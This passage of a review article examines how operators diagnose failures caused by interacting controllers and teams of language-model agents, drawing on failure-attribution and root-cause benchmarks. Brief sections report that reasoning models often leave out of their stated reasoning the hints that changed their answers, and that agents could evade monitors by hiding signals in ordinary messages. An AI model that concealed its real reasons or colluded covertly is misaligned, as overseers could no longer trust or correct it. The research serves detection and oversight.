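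This approach requires a detailed causal model. Investigators need every agent's policy, the rules by which the environment changes, and an assumption about how chance events would have turned out in the alternative history. They also need to know about B beforehand. Different models can fit the same records and give different answers. Triantafyllou and colleagues make an assumption that rules this out, but accept that such assumptions often fail in practice.

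The method was tested in a simulation in which an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a simulated clinician accepts or overrides them. In one failed treatment, a different decision by the clinician at step 10 would have had an 82 percent chance of leading to success. Of those 82 percentage points, 37.4 came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 44.6 came from the patient's condition.

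The researchers then examined 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have prevented a failure. For each, they calculated the effect that passes through the clinician alone and the effect that passes through the AI alone. The sum of the two differed from their combined effect by up to 95 percent. This is strong evidence, at least in a simulation, that an investigator can't always understand a team by analyzing its members separately and adding up the results. The Shapley division does add up to the combined effect, but only because the calculation includes both agents acting together.

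### Explanations passed between subsystems

*Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) proposes building explanations into the system itself. Each part of a machine, such as a self-driving car, would output reasons for its behavior in a common symbolic language. Other parts would receive these reasons, and a higher layer would use them to reconcile conflicts, make decisions and assemble a causal account for the user. The one-page proposal includes no experiment and no detailed procedure for reconciling conflicts, so its value depends on what a higher layer could realistically detect.

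A higher layer should do best at catching contradictions. At Three Mile Island, the control system had signaled the relief valve to close, but the pipe downstream was hot. A higher layer with a rule that a closed valve means a cool pipe could have flagged the conflict, although the valve's earlier leak would have made the rule less reliable. If a heater and a cooler were working against each other on the same tank, a rule against running both at once would catch it.

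The higher layer would do worse when the controllers' reasons agree. Each of the two voltage controllers would correctly report a large deviation and a correction in the right direction. Hundreds of data centers could report, without contradicting one another, that they had counted three voltage dips and switched to backup power. The problem in both cases is the combined effect, so the higher layer would need a rule that adds up gains or megawatts. Whoever writes that rule needs to know how the controllers affect one another. Gilpin wants such systems to anticipate failures instead of justifying them afterwards, but a higher layer can only anticipate the kinds of failure that its rules cover.

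Some rules, however, are general enough to catch faults that nobody anticipated. A higher layer that checks conservation of mass could detect an unforeseen leak, as an operator can with a mass balance on a display. It might not identify the cause, but it would show that the separate explanations don't account for what the plant is doing.

### Explaining several controllers of real infrastructure

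*MARLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is the closest of these tools to a control room. It was built for four learned traffic signals on a simulated 2 × 2 grid. For each signal, it computes SHAP values and trains decision trees that imitate the network. Bands between the signals show how many of one signal's features affect another's decisions. The user can also compare the signals' timelines and replay the traffic.

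One researcher used it to investigate a training run in which vehicles lost less speed than in any other run, yet the agents earned a poor reward. Two signals had kept the east–west lights green throughout. North–south traffic built up until some cars were stuck inside the junctions and blocked east–west traffic too. The researcher worked this out mainly from the timelines, the performance measures and the replay. The SHAP values ranked the north–south queue as an important input, even though the signals were letting it grow. An operator who saw only that ranking might have assumed that the signals were dealing with the queue.

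The bands have a similar weakness. Their width reflects the number of features, not cars, so a wide band may not mean a large effect on traffic. They also show only the influence on an agent's decision, which is half of the loop between two junctions.

Six experts, who had also helped set the tool's requirements, tried it and found it useful. Ten students with a background in traffic engineering and reinforcement learning gave it average ratings above 5.7 out of 7 on every question. These ratings show that the users liked the tool, but they don't measure whether it led them to correct diagnoses.

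More recent work on infrastructure has not filled this gap. Gozlan and Goldman cover one traffic signal and have yet to run their planned user studies. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* suggests that payments from grid companies could steer separate building controllers toward what the grid needs. Such payments would change the controllers' behavior without explaining how they interact. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a team of language-model agents that resolves problems on standard test grids and gives readable explanations. None of these studies asked operators to diagnose a failure that several learned controllers had caused together.

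The congested training run in Zhang and colleagues' study would make a good first test. Researchers could give one group of traffic operators the SHAP values and decision trees for all four signals, and another group the timelines and the replay. They could count how many in each group noticed that the north–south queue was also blocking the cars that had a green light.

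## Finding the agent at fault in teams of language models

Unlike a learned traffic signal, whose reasons researchers have to compute afterwards, a language-model agent writes down its reasons as it works. It plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser, reads the result and repeats. In a team, it also sends messages to other agents. Almost every step in the team's log therefore comes with a readable explanation from the agent that took it. If these explanations were enough for a diagnosis, someone reading the log should be able to find what went wrong.

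The agents in the studies below answered questions, wrote software or handled customer requests. None of them ran infrastructure.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could find the error. Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 logs from 127 teams that failed to answer real-world questions requiring tools. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, one per question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other logs came from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that engineers designed by hand, and the longest has 130 steps.

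Three experts split the logs among themselves and labeled each log with one agent, one step and a reason. Each expert marked between 15 and 30 percent of their labels as uncertain. The three discussed those cases until they all agreed, then checked one another's labels.

They looked for the step with the *decisive error*. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If a log has several decisive errors, they chose the earliest.

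Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, examine the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it noticed an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent at fault, and was correct 53.5 percent of the time on average. Reading step by step was best for identifying the exact step, and was correct 14.2 percent of the time. On the short logs, the whole-log method found the step about 13 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for random guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the step.

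An operator who knows only which agent made the error can switch it off or replace it, but must also know at which step to see which of its outputs the other agents have since relied on. The methods were more useful when applied to all of Magentic-One's logs together, where each correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve, but it doesn't help an operator with one failed task.

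### Better models and a map of the log

Scores had risen a long way by August 2026. That month, in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) reported a new record for the short logs, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The table shows the percentage correct when the model was not given the right answer to the team's task.

| Method and model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
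|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once, GPT-4o | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Whole log at once, Opus 5 | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Influence graph, Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

An earlier method, CHIEF, named the right agent more often in Magentic-One's logs, at 72.4 percent, and matched the 29.3 percent for the step.

Most of the improvement in identifying the exact step came from the newer model. The rest came from a map of how the agents had influenced one another. One agent makes the map by reading the log, grouping the steps into actions, and noting what each action received and produced. It draws an arrow between two actions when the later one reused the earlier one's work in a way connected to the failure. A second agent starts from a suspicious action and follows the arrows backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier action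 only if it can confirm from the original log that the later one inherited the error.

This is useful evidence about the second requirement for diagnosing an interaction failure, knowing how the controllers affect one another. The log already contained the agents' individual explanations. With the same model, adding the map and a way to follow it raised the number of logs in which the step was correctly identified from 58 to 69 of 125. The older Claude Sonnet 4 gained much more on errors at step 5 or later, from 10.8 to 40.5 percent. But the method had to infer the map's arrows from the log, and some of them may be wrong.

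These may no longer be the best results. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a trained method that beat the strongest competitor tested by 5.65 percentage points on the short logs and 9.19 on Magentic-One's. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that Opus 5, with an ordinary prompt, named the right agent in 82.1 percent of the Magentic-One logs tested and the right step in 35.7 percent. These percentages imply that only 28 of those logs were tested, though, and 10 correct steps out of 28 is compatible with a true rate of about 21 to 54 percent.

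### What the agents read

A record of what each agent wrote may not be enough to identify the agent at fault, because an agent can give a sensible reason for a wrong answer if its instructions were wrong or a message to it left out a detail. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers could not reliably locate the error in at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases, because the logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs.

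The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures, each recorded with the agents' inputs and a description of the system. A model that could search the complete record named the right agent in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent. Without the inputs and the description, those figures fell to about 54 and 17 percent. Recording the inputs is therefore a simple way to make a team easier to diagnose, and operators should probably insist on it.

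Rerunning the system from a suspected step, to see whether a different action would have helped, raised step accuracy a little further, to 33.3 percent. Operators can do this with a team of models that answers questions, but they would need a good simulator to do it for a live power grid, which they cannot rewind.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* that the diagnosing model doesn't have to be large. They repeatedly retrained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, while improving the software that gives it tools and instructions. It then outperformed the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14 percentage points at naming the agent at fault on TraceElephant.

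### Whether one agent and one step are at fault

All these scores depend on each failure having one correct answer, but benchmarks define that answer differently. Chen and colleagues blame a step only once no one responsible for catching the error is left to do so. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) study single agents and look for the first action after which the task can no longer succeed.

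Suppose a research agent invents a bank account number at step 3, a checking agent approves it at step 5, and a third agent sends an irreversible payment to that account at step 8.

| Rule | Step at fault |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, the invented number |
| Chen and colleagues | 5, the missed check |
| Naagarajan and Streif | 8, the payment |

Each rule is reasonable for some purpose. A developer who wants fewer invented numbers would look at step 3, while an operator who wants to know how late they could have stepped in would look at step 8. A method that scores well under one rule could score badly under another and still be just as useful.

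People also disagree when they have the same instructions. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 logs and could blame as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, only 16.2 percent were blamed by all three, and 56.1 percent were blamed by just one. Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas about how to do the task. One expert may expect the team to search the web first, while another thinks it can start by writing code. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who had to choose one step, agreed more. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

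In and colleagues conclude that language models only looked bad at this task because benchmarks accepted a single answer. They asked models for several diagnoses, ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them, and gave the most credit when the steps that most experts had blamed were near the top. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs, compared with 0.31 for random rankings. On Magentic-One's logs it scored 0.44, compared with 0.13. The model is much better than chance, but 0.44 is a long way from the experts' ranking, so accepting only one answer explains only part of the poor results.

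A ranked list of suspects is probably more useful to an operator than one name, because the operator can check the first few. It could also save time. The experts in the study by In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes for each of Magentic-One's logs, which averaged 33 steps, and an operator will rarely have that long during an incident.

A more basic problem is that a failed run may have no decisive step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) defines the task as finding a set of steps, because several errors often compound. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had given up while success was still possible. By convention, the step where it gave up is labeled decisive, and that is usually the end of the run. Always picking the last step, regardless of what happened in the run, therefore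 matched the label 67 to 96 percent of the time on their data. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, this rule did little better than chance.

The two voltage controllers that overcorrect together don't have a natural decisive step either. If one of them skipped its first correction, the deviation would shrink to −0.2 but then grow again, and the protective equipment would disconnect everything at step 13 instead of step 7. A first correction of exactly the right size would bring the deviation to zero, but the next disturbance would start it growing again. The remedy is to lower the gains, which changes every step.

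### High scores without a diagnosis

Even when a benchmark has clear answers, a method may get them right without identifying what went wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines Who&When Pro, a later benchmark whose creators insert an error into a run and ask which step is faulty. In one run, an agent declared a book ready to be put in its place, although an earlier step had noted that the book was not there. A person would catch this by comparing the two steps.

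Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that uses only the words of one step at a time, so it can't compare steps with each other. It found the inserted error in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95 percent of runs of another, apparently because the inserted text reads differently from the rest.

Language models trained on the benchmark's labels learned a different shortcut. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the error, and the trained models came to rely on this. Their accuracy was nearly 100 percent, but it fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

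The classifier did much worse on natural errors, which agents made on their own. On another benchmark, AFTraj, it found 20 percent of them, while GPT-4.1, which could read all the steps so far, found 54.5 percent. Finding natural errors seems to require some comparison between steps, so operators should give more weight to scores on these errors.

### Failures that lie between agents

The best-known classification of failures in agent teams, from Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), lists 14 types and is based on more than 1,600 logs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concludes from it that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as the errors of individual models.

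Roughly a third of the failures fell into the category that Cemri and colleagues call inter-agent misalignment, which includes withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. This figure is only a rough estimate of the share of interaction failures. The category also includes cases in which an agent's action contradicts its own reasoning, which a per-controller explanation could expose. But some failures in the system design category may be interaction failures, since agents with badly designed roles can each follow instructions and still fail together.

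A team might also fail through diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for another to handle. An agent might check for problems less often if it can rely on its teammates to do so.

This could outweigh the benefit of having more agents. Suppose an agent working alone would investigate a warning 90 percent of the time. If five agents were each that likely to investigate, they would almost never all fail to do so. But if each of the five investigates only 30 percent of the time because the others might do it, the chance that none of them investigates is 0.7 to the power of 5, or about 17 percent, compared with 10 percent for the single agent.

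Logs are poorly suited to finding this kind of failure because a check that nobody made leaves no entry. If the agents explained themselves, each might reasonably say that checking was another agent's job. Any of the five could have prevented the failure, so a method that has to name one agent can only choose by convention, such as blaming the first to see the warning. The operator needs to know that nobody was clearly responsible for checking, which is a fact about the team.

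*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes two related dangers. In conformity bias, agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models all fail on the same input, much as the Virginia data centers with the same counting rule all disconnected from the grid after the same dips.

### Three reasons why component explanations might fail

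Zhu and colleagues argued in January 2026 that explanations of single components cannot account for the failure of a whole agent system. They gave three reasons but ran no experiment. The studies of agent logs provide some evidence on each reason.

Explanations of individual controllers are hard to combine partly because they come in incompatible forms, but a common form is clearly not enough to find the fault. Who&When mostly avoids this problem because everything in it is text, and GPT-4o still found the right step only 14 percent of the time. Layout also matters. Bakish and colleagues raised Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the short logs from 20.6 to 48.4 percent just by grouping each agent's consecutive steps together, without changing the text, so much of the model's difficulty had been with the layout.

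Zhu and colleagues' second reason, that an error may surface many steps after it occurs, has the best support. Sonnet 4 rarely located errors from step 5 onward when it read the raw log. With the influence graph, it located about 40 percent of them, so late symptoms make an error harder, but not impossible, to trace. The graph combines the agents' own records with the links between them, which fits Zhu and colleagues' view that component explanations are necessary but insufficient.

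Their third reason is that a system in commercial use works on many tasks at once. One failure may be buried among thousands of explanations, and it may come from competition for a shared resource rather than a bad decision. This can't be tested on Who&When, because each log covers one task and only one agent acts at a time.

Tagging every log entry with its task is an easy way to solve part of the problem, but it wouldn't reveal competition between teams. Suppose a database can handle 100 requests a minute and ten teams each send it 12. Each team's log would show that some requests timed out and the agent tried again, but no single log would show the total of 120. An operator would find the cause much faster on a system-level display of the database's load.

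The Amazon outage also depended on programs that acted at the same time, and Amazon's engineers had to reconstruct the order of events from several records. Zhu and colleagues are probably right that concurrency is a serious difficulty, but benchmarks in which agents take turns can't show how serious it is.

### Whether the stated reasons are true

A log of a model's stated reasons can mislead if they are not its real reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are old, so current rates may differ.

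In a team, the hint could be a message from another agent. If an agent acts on the message without mentioning it, its stated reason omits the connection between the two agents, which is what an investigator most needs. This is another reason to keep a complete record of inputs, which would at least show that the agent had received the message.

The diagnosing model may also compute information that its answer doesn't reflect. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that extract information from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. The small model Qwen 7B never found the right step in Magentic-One's logs, whether it read them whole or step by step. A probe on its activations found the right step in 28.6 percent of the logs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models' activations contain more information about the failure than their answers do.

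That may be too generous to the models. The probes learned from labeled logs, while the prompted models had no such training, and Xu and Gao's results show how much a simple classifier can achieve with surface cues. But Zheng and colleagues also found parts of the network that tend to focus on the faulty step. Connecting these to the parts that produce the answer raised Qwen 7B's own step accuracy on the short logs from at most 14.3 percent to 30.2 percent. They used labeled logs to choose which parts to connect, so this result only partly answers the objection. An operator would need a model with accessible internals to use these methods.

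### Reading the agents' activations

Researchers can also read the activations of the agent that does the work. Naagarajan and Streif recorded them just before each step and calculated what was normal in successful runs, so their method needs no examples of failure. They then scored each new run by how far its most unusual step was from normal.

Given one failed run and one successful run, the method scored the failed run higher about 79 percent of the time. The figure was 55 percent for a similar comparison of the runs' text and 43 percent, slightly worse than chance, for a language model that judged whether each run had failed. The failures were hard to see because the agents ended with polite, fluent messages and no error.

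This would help an operator notice trouble more than diagnose it. For runs in which the agent gave up, none of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif tested located the step better than always naming the last step. False alarms are a problem too. If 10 of 1,000 runs fail, and the monitor flags all 10 along with 10 percent of the successful ones, then 99 of the 109 flagged runs are fine. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the scores to decide which runs to review first.

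To detect coordination, a monitor has to read several agents together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents could evade monitoring by hiding signals in ordinary-looking messages. Suppose two trading agents are meant to act independently, and a probe on each one's activations shows that it plans to bid high half the time. Each looks normal by itself. If they are independent, their plans should match about half the time, so a monitor that reads both and finds that they nearly always match has detected a connection that doesn't appear in either agent's log.

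The operator would still have to find out what the connection is. Both agents might be reacting to the same news, which would be harmless, or they might have developed a private signal. A joint reading gives the operator a reason to investigate a particular pair of agents, and perhaps separate them, but it doesn't explain how they coordinate.

It also requires access to every agent's internals. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from different organizations interact, failures can arise that no single organization's controls can reach. One company may then be able to read its own agents' logs and activations but not those of the agents they deal with, just as the grid operators in Virginia could not see the counters inside the data centers.

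## AI systems that diagnose outages from every component's records

An AI system might be able to read thousands of component records during an outage, which people can't do. It could collect the records, follow the connections between components and work out their combined effect much faster than an operator could. This is the most promising reply to the doubts about per-controller explanations. Most of the evidence comes from cloud software, where several companies already sell such systems.

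### Metrics, logs and traces

A large website usually consists of many small programs, known as services, that call one another over a network. They keep three main kinds of record. A metric is a number measured over time, such as a service's error rate. A log is a list of messages that a service writes about its activity. A trace follows one request through the services that handle it.

To make a trace, the first service gives the request an identifier and passes it along with every call. Each service records when its part of the work began and ended, and which call caused it. Software then joins these records into a tree.

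Suppose a shop's web page calls an order service, which calls a payment service, which calls a database. Each caller makes up to three attempts if a call fails. When the database stops responding, one click can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database calls. The payment service's log shows nine payment requests with three attempts each, which looks like heavy traffic during a database failure. A trace shows all 27 calls under one click, so an operator can see that the services' retries are multiplying the load on the failing database.

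A trace therefore records some of the ways components affect one another, which per-controller explanations leave out, but it mainly covers calls. Two services can slow each other down by competing for the same processor without either calling the other. The Amazon programs that together erased DynamoDB's addresses didn't call each other either, so a trace of one program's work would not have included the other's.

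### What the benchmarks count as a correct diagnosis

Microsoft's root cause analysis benchmark, *OpenRCA* (2025), has 335 failures from three business software systems, with 68 gigabytes of metrics, logs and traces. Each task covers half an hour of records and has one or two root causes (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026, *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*). Depending on the question, the AI has to name the faulty component, the reason for the fault, the time it began (to within 60 seconds), or some combination of these.

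The best system scored 11.3 percent in January 2025. By July 2026, the best published scores, from a system called RCAFlow, were between 34 and 47 percent, depending on which of the three software systems had failed. Much of the improvement came from giving the AI a knowledge base of what particular faults look like. Without it, RCAFlow scored between 10 and 16 percent.

Gopal and Krishnan found a similar effect. They used the known answers to one deployment's failures to derive rules, then tried the rules on a second deployment of the same software. The rules raised the score from 14.1 to 35.9 percent, with the same evidence available both times. This is encouraging for a company that has diagnosed many failures of its own system, but it's unclear how well such rules would work on different software.

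On another benchmark, *ITBench* (Jha et al.), AI agents resolved 11.4 percent of reliability scenarios. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) adapts ITBench into 59 saved incidents that a model can examine but not change. The model lists the components it identifies as causes. It scores zero if it misses a true cause; otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct. If an incident has one true cause, listing that cause and one wrong component scores 50 percent.

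Claude Opus 4.7 led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 47 percent in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol was first with 56.2 percent. Longer investigations did not reliably improve scores. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30 percent, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46 percent. Models that investigated longer tended to add symptoms to their list of causes.

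In *RCAEval*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 735 failures from three microservice systems. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) describes the 11 types of fault behind these failures as problems with resources, the network or the code. The aim is to identify the service where each failure started and the metrics or logs that point to it.

All three benchmarks require an AI system to identify what is at fault, and ITBench-AA requires the smallest set of *independent* root causes. This suits the common and difficult problem of one broken part disturbing many healthy ones, but not the two voltage controllers that overcorrect together, because neither is a cause independently of the other. Even a score of 100 percent on ITBench-AA wouldn't show whether an AI system can diagnose an interaction failure.

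### A benchmark with true interactions

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes some failures that come from interactions. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The 90 problems run on live test systems, where an agent can read metrics, logs and traces, run commands and try repairs.

In one problem, a hotel booking application's services wait only 50 milliseconds for an answer and then retry up to 30 times. The researchers send the application 3,000 requests a second and briefly overload the processors. Calls time out and the services all retry at once, which keeps the system overloaded after the initial disturbance ends. Amazon's server manager got stuck in much the same way in October 2025.

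No agent identified both interacting components in any failure of this kind. The agents reliably found the application's part of the problem, which was visible in traces and configuration files, but did not connect it to the shortage of computing resources. In one run, OpenAI's Codex found the shortage but dismissed the application's part as a side effect.

The table shows how often agents diagnosed failures correctly when the researchers added no unrelated disturbances:

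| Agent and model | 34 problems from older benchmarks | 13 new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 38.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.5% | 25.6% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 70.6% | 33.3% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 42.2% | 15.4% |

Interactions don't explain the whole fall, because the new kinds of failure also include hardware faults. When a disk returned intermittent errors, for instance, the agents diagnosed an application fault and none proposed checking the disk. The sample is also small, and luck probably explains why Claude Code's rate of diagnosing and repairing the new failures rose from 28 to 49 percent when the researchers added distractions. Newer models may do better, but the improvement on ITBench-AA since May can't establish that.

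Distractions lowered every agent's diagnosis rate across the full set of 90 problems. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and sometimes found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it was unrelated to that anomaly.

### Naming the service and tracing the path

An AI system can also name the right component without correctly tracing how the failure spread. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately in *Beyond Fault Localization*. They mapped the path from the faulty service to the visible symptom in 500 failures caused by deliberately introduced faults, then compared these maps with the ones AI agents produced in 5,000 runs.

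They scored the services and the links between them on the same scale:

*F*₁ = 2 × (items in both maps) / (items in the agent's map + items in the true map)

Suppose a fault spread from A to B to C to D. An agent that names all four services scores 1 on services. If only one of the three links it draws is correct, it scores 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33 on links.

The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, named a faulty service in 90 percent of cases. Its average score was 0.79 for services and 0.64 for links. With the cheaper model Qwen3.5-Plus, the same agent named a faulty service in 79 percent of cases. But among the cases that each model got right, the two mapped the connections about equally well, with link scores of 0.67 and 0.66.

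The agents had traces showing how services were connected, but often didn't use them to test their claims. In 54 percent of Sonnet's failed runs and 68 percent of Qwen's, the agent never checked the calls between the two services it claimed were linked. In 86 percent of its failed runs, Sonnet misread what a measurement meant, which could make it confuse the caller with the service being called.

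An explicit map of the connections may help, as it did for models that searched the logs of agent teams. *Causely* (2026), a study of the commercial product of the same name, reports that an AI agent with only raw records invented an incident in a healthy system. When the agent also had the product's model of causes and effects, it diagnosed every root cause correctly. Because the product is on sale, independent researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the perfect score.

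### Evidence from companies

*The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026), the largest field report, comes from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. It describes CoreSec, a system that uses fixed rules instead of a language model to find which cable or switch caused a customer's network trouble. This is difficult because up to 1 percent of links show some fault at any time, and most of those faults are harmless.

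Azure's earlier systems added up warning signals and identified the component with the highest score as the cause, so they reported a fault even when the network was fine. Their false positive rate was 18 to 22 percent. CoreSec also uses the network's layout. If at least two thirds of the switches below a larger switch look unhealthy, it identifies the larger switch as the cause and rules out the smaller ones. It gives no answer when evidence is missing or contradictory.

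CoreSec handled more than 700,000 incidents over three years. False positives fell below 1 percent, and the share of incidents without an answer fell from 10 to 1.5 percent. This saved Microsoft the work of three full-time engineers. These results are strong evidence that combining component records with a map of their connections can work in practice, but the new system also introduced the option of giving no answer, so the map may explain only part of the improvement. The task is also narrow, because CoreSec looks for one faulty cable or switch in a network with a regular layout, after another system has raised an alarm.

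*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes how Claude Code, a language model agent, diagnosed eight incidents in a company's system for sending marketing messages. Five of the incidents depended on programs running at the same time, and in all five the agent began with a wrong cause.

In one incident, a change made a program read a batch of database rows earlier than before. Another program deleted some of those rows before the first could update them, and the first stopped without sending anything. The agent initially blamed an unrelated problem from weeks earlier. In another incident, the agent gave six wrong explanations for slow sending before finding the cause, which was a limit on how many items the system retried at a time.

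The agent could read all the code, but the code shows only which orders of events are possible. To learn which order had occurred, the agent needed records of who held each database lock, and these were often gone by the time it looked. One error message would have named the programs in a deadlock, where each waits for a lock the other holds, but the logging software had cut it short. Better records would have helped even with no change to the AI. Pinto found a gap in access to such evidence in all five incidents and a reasoning error in four of them.

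The agent eventually reached the right diagnosis every time. But Pinto says its wrong guesses were caught only because a person knew enough about concurrent programs to ask for the right evidence. Pinto was that person and classified the errors alone, and most of the agent's work ran on a cheaper DeepSeek model, so the account is useful but doesn't measure what the best AI can do. No controlled study appears to have compared on-call engineers with and without such a tool.

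Amazon had a similar experience after its October 2025 outage. Engineers gave the company's assistant, Amazon Q, three log files and the code, and asked for the sequence of events. According to Kazuya's transcript of Craig Howard's talk, the assistant placed the first failure at 11:49:33 PM, although the trouble had begun at 11:48. It had found an effect of the deletion instead of the cause. But its answer showed the engineers which part of the logs to read closely, and they worked out the rest.

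Howard commented that the assistant might not be the smartest operator but doesn't get tired. Some of the differences it found between the engineers' mathematical model and the code were harmless simplifications, and the engineers had to separate these from the differences that had created the race condition. They did this work after the outage, so it isn't evidence that the assistant could have diagnosed the race condition while the outage was happening.

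### The regress objection

Operators who use an AI system to understand their controllers may also need a way to understand that system. The reasons it gives are another explanation of a single AI component, and they can be wrong or incomplete, just as explanations of the controllers can. *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) reports that when a diagnosis agent at Microsoft fails to resolve an incident, on-call engineers often inspect its records, adjust its instructions and run it again by hand.

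A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) grades both the diagnosis and the evidence for it on 754 cases. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites its results as 0.76 for naming the root cause and 0.38 for completing the chain of evidence. In software repair, *DataTrace* (2026) cites a finding that up to 23 percent of successful fixes came from chaotic or unverified work, depending on the model.

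An operator can check a cause proposed by an AI system even if the system's reasoning is unreadable. Finding a cause among thousands of records is hard, but testing one candidate can be easy. Suppose the system claims that two voltage controllers are overcorrecting together. If so, after one is switched off, the next deviation should be a fifth the size of the last and on the other side of the target. If the swings were instead caused by a large machine nearby starting and stopping, they would continue. The operator can therefore distinguish the two explanations in one step.

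Operators can check a diagnosis by rolling back a recent change to see whether the trouble stops, or by replaying recorded traffic on a copy of the system. They can also work out what else would be true if the diagnosis were right, and look for it in existing records. If retries are multiplying in the shop example, traces from the outage should contain up to 27 database calls per click. Checking existing records is often the safest method because it only involves reading data.

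A successful repair is only slight evidence that the diagnosis behind it was correct, so an operator who accepts a diagnosis because the repair worked may be overconfident. Restarting a service, for example, fixes many problems whatever their cause. In SREGym without added distractions, Claude Code repaired 75.6 percent of failures, and both correctly diagnosed and repaired 60.7 percent. Its diagnosis was therefore correct in about 80 percent of the failures it repaired (60.7 / 75.6), compared with 73 percent of all failures.

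A better check is to try to reproduce the failure. Restarting the hotel application might end the retry storm, but the storm would return at the next surge. If the AI identifies the retry limit as the cause, the operator can lower the limit and repeat the surge on a test copy. Fu and colleagues grade repairs this way on 20 tasks. They keep traffic running, restart the affected service or trigger the fault again, and check that the agent hasn't damaged protected data. The best AI system passed 64.3 percent of the time.

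To check an AI system's diagnosis, the operator has to know which other causes are plausible and what would distinguish them. This takes some understanding of how the components interact, though much less than diagnosing the failure from scratch. The AI system could suggest a check, but if it has overlooked the true cause, it may suggest a check that its wrong diagnosis would also pass.

### When a check is too slow or too dangerous

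Pinto's agent often tested an idea by changing the live system and waiting for the result. Each release took about twelve minutes, and the team needed as many as three for one incident. Testing on a copy of the system would have avoided some of the waiting, but the copy ran an older version and lacked the heavy traffic that caused the deadlocks. Amazon's race condition would have been even harder to reproduce.

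Power grids leave much less time for diagnosis. The fastest agent in SREGym took an average of 114 seconds to submit a diagnosis, not including time to check it. That average counts unfinished runs as 30 minutes, so a typical run may be quicker. In both 2024 and 2026, the data centers in Virginia disconnected from the grid in less than 114 seconds.

Some checks could also do more harm than a wrong diagnosis. A company that rolls back its software still can't unsend a duplicate message that has reached a customer. A grid operator who disconnects power plants one by one to see which is causing an oscillation might trigger a blackout. The operators at Three Mile Island were similarly afraid to restore the full flow of emergency water.

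Letting the AI carry out the check adds another risk. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which 40 to 62 percent of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. In another study they cite, human database administrators repaired 93.4 percent of problems safely, compared with 17.9 percent for the best automated system. Operators should therefore be more willing to let an AI system read records than experiment on live equipment.

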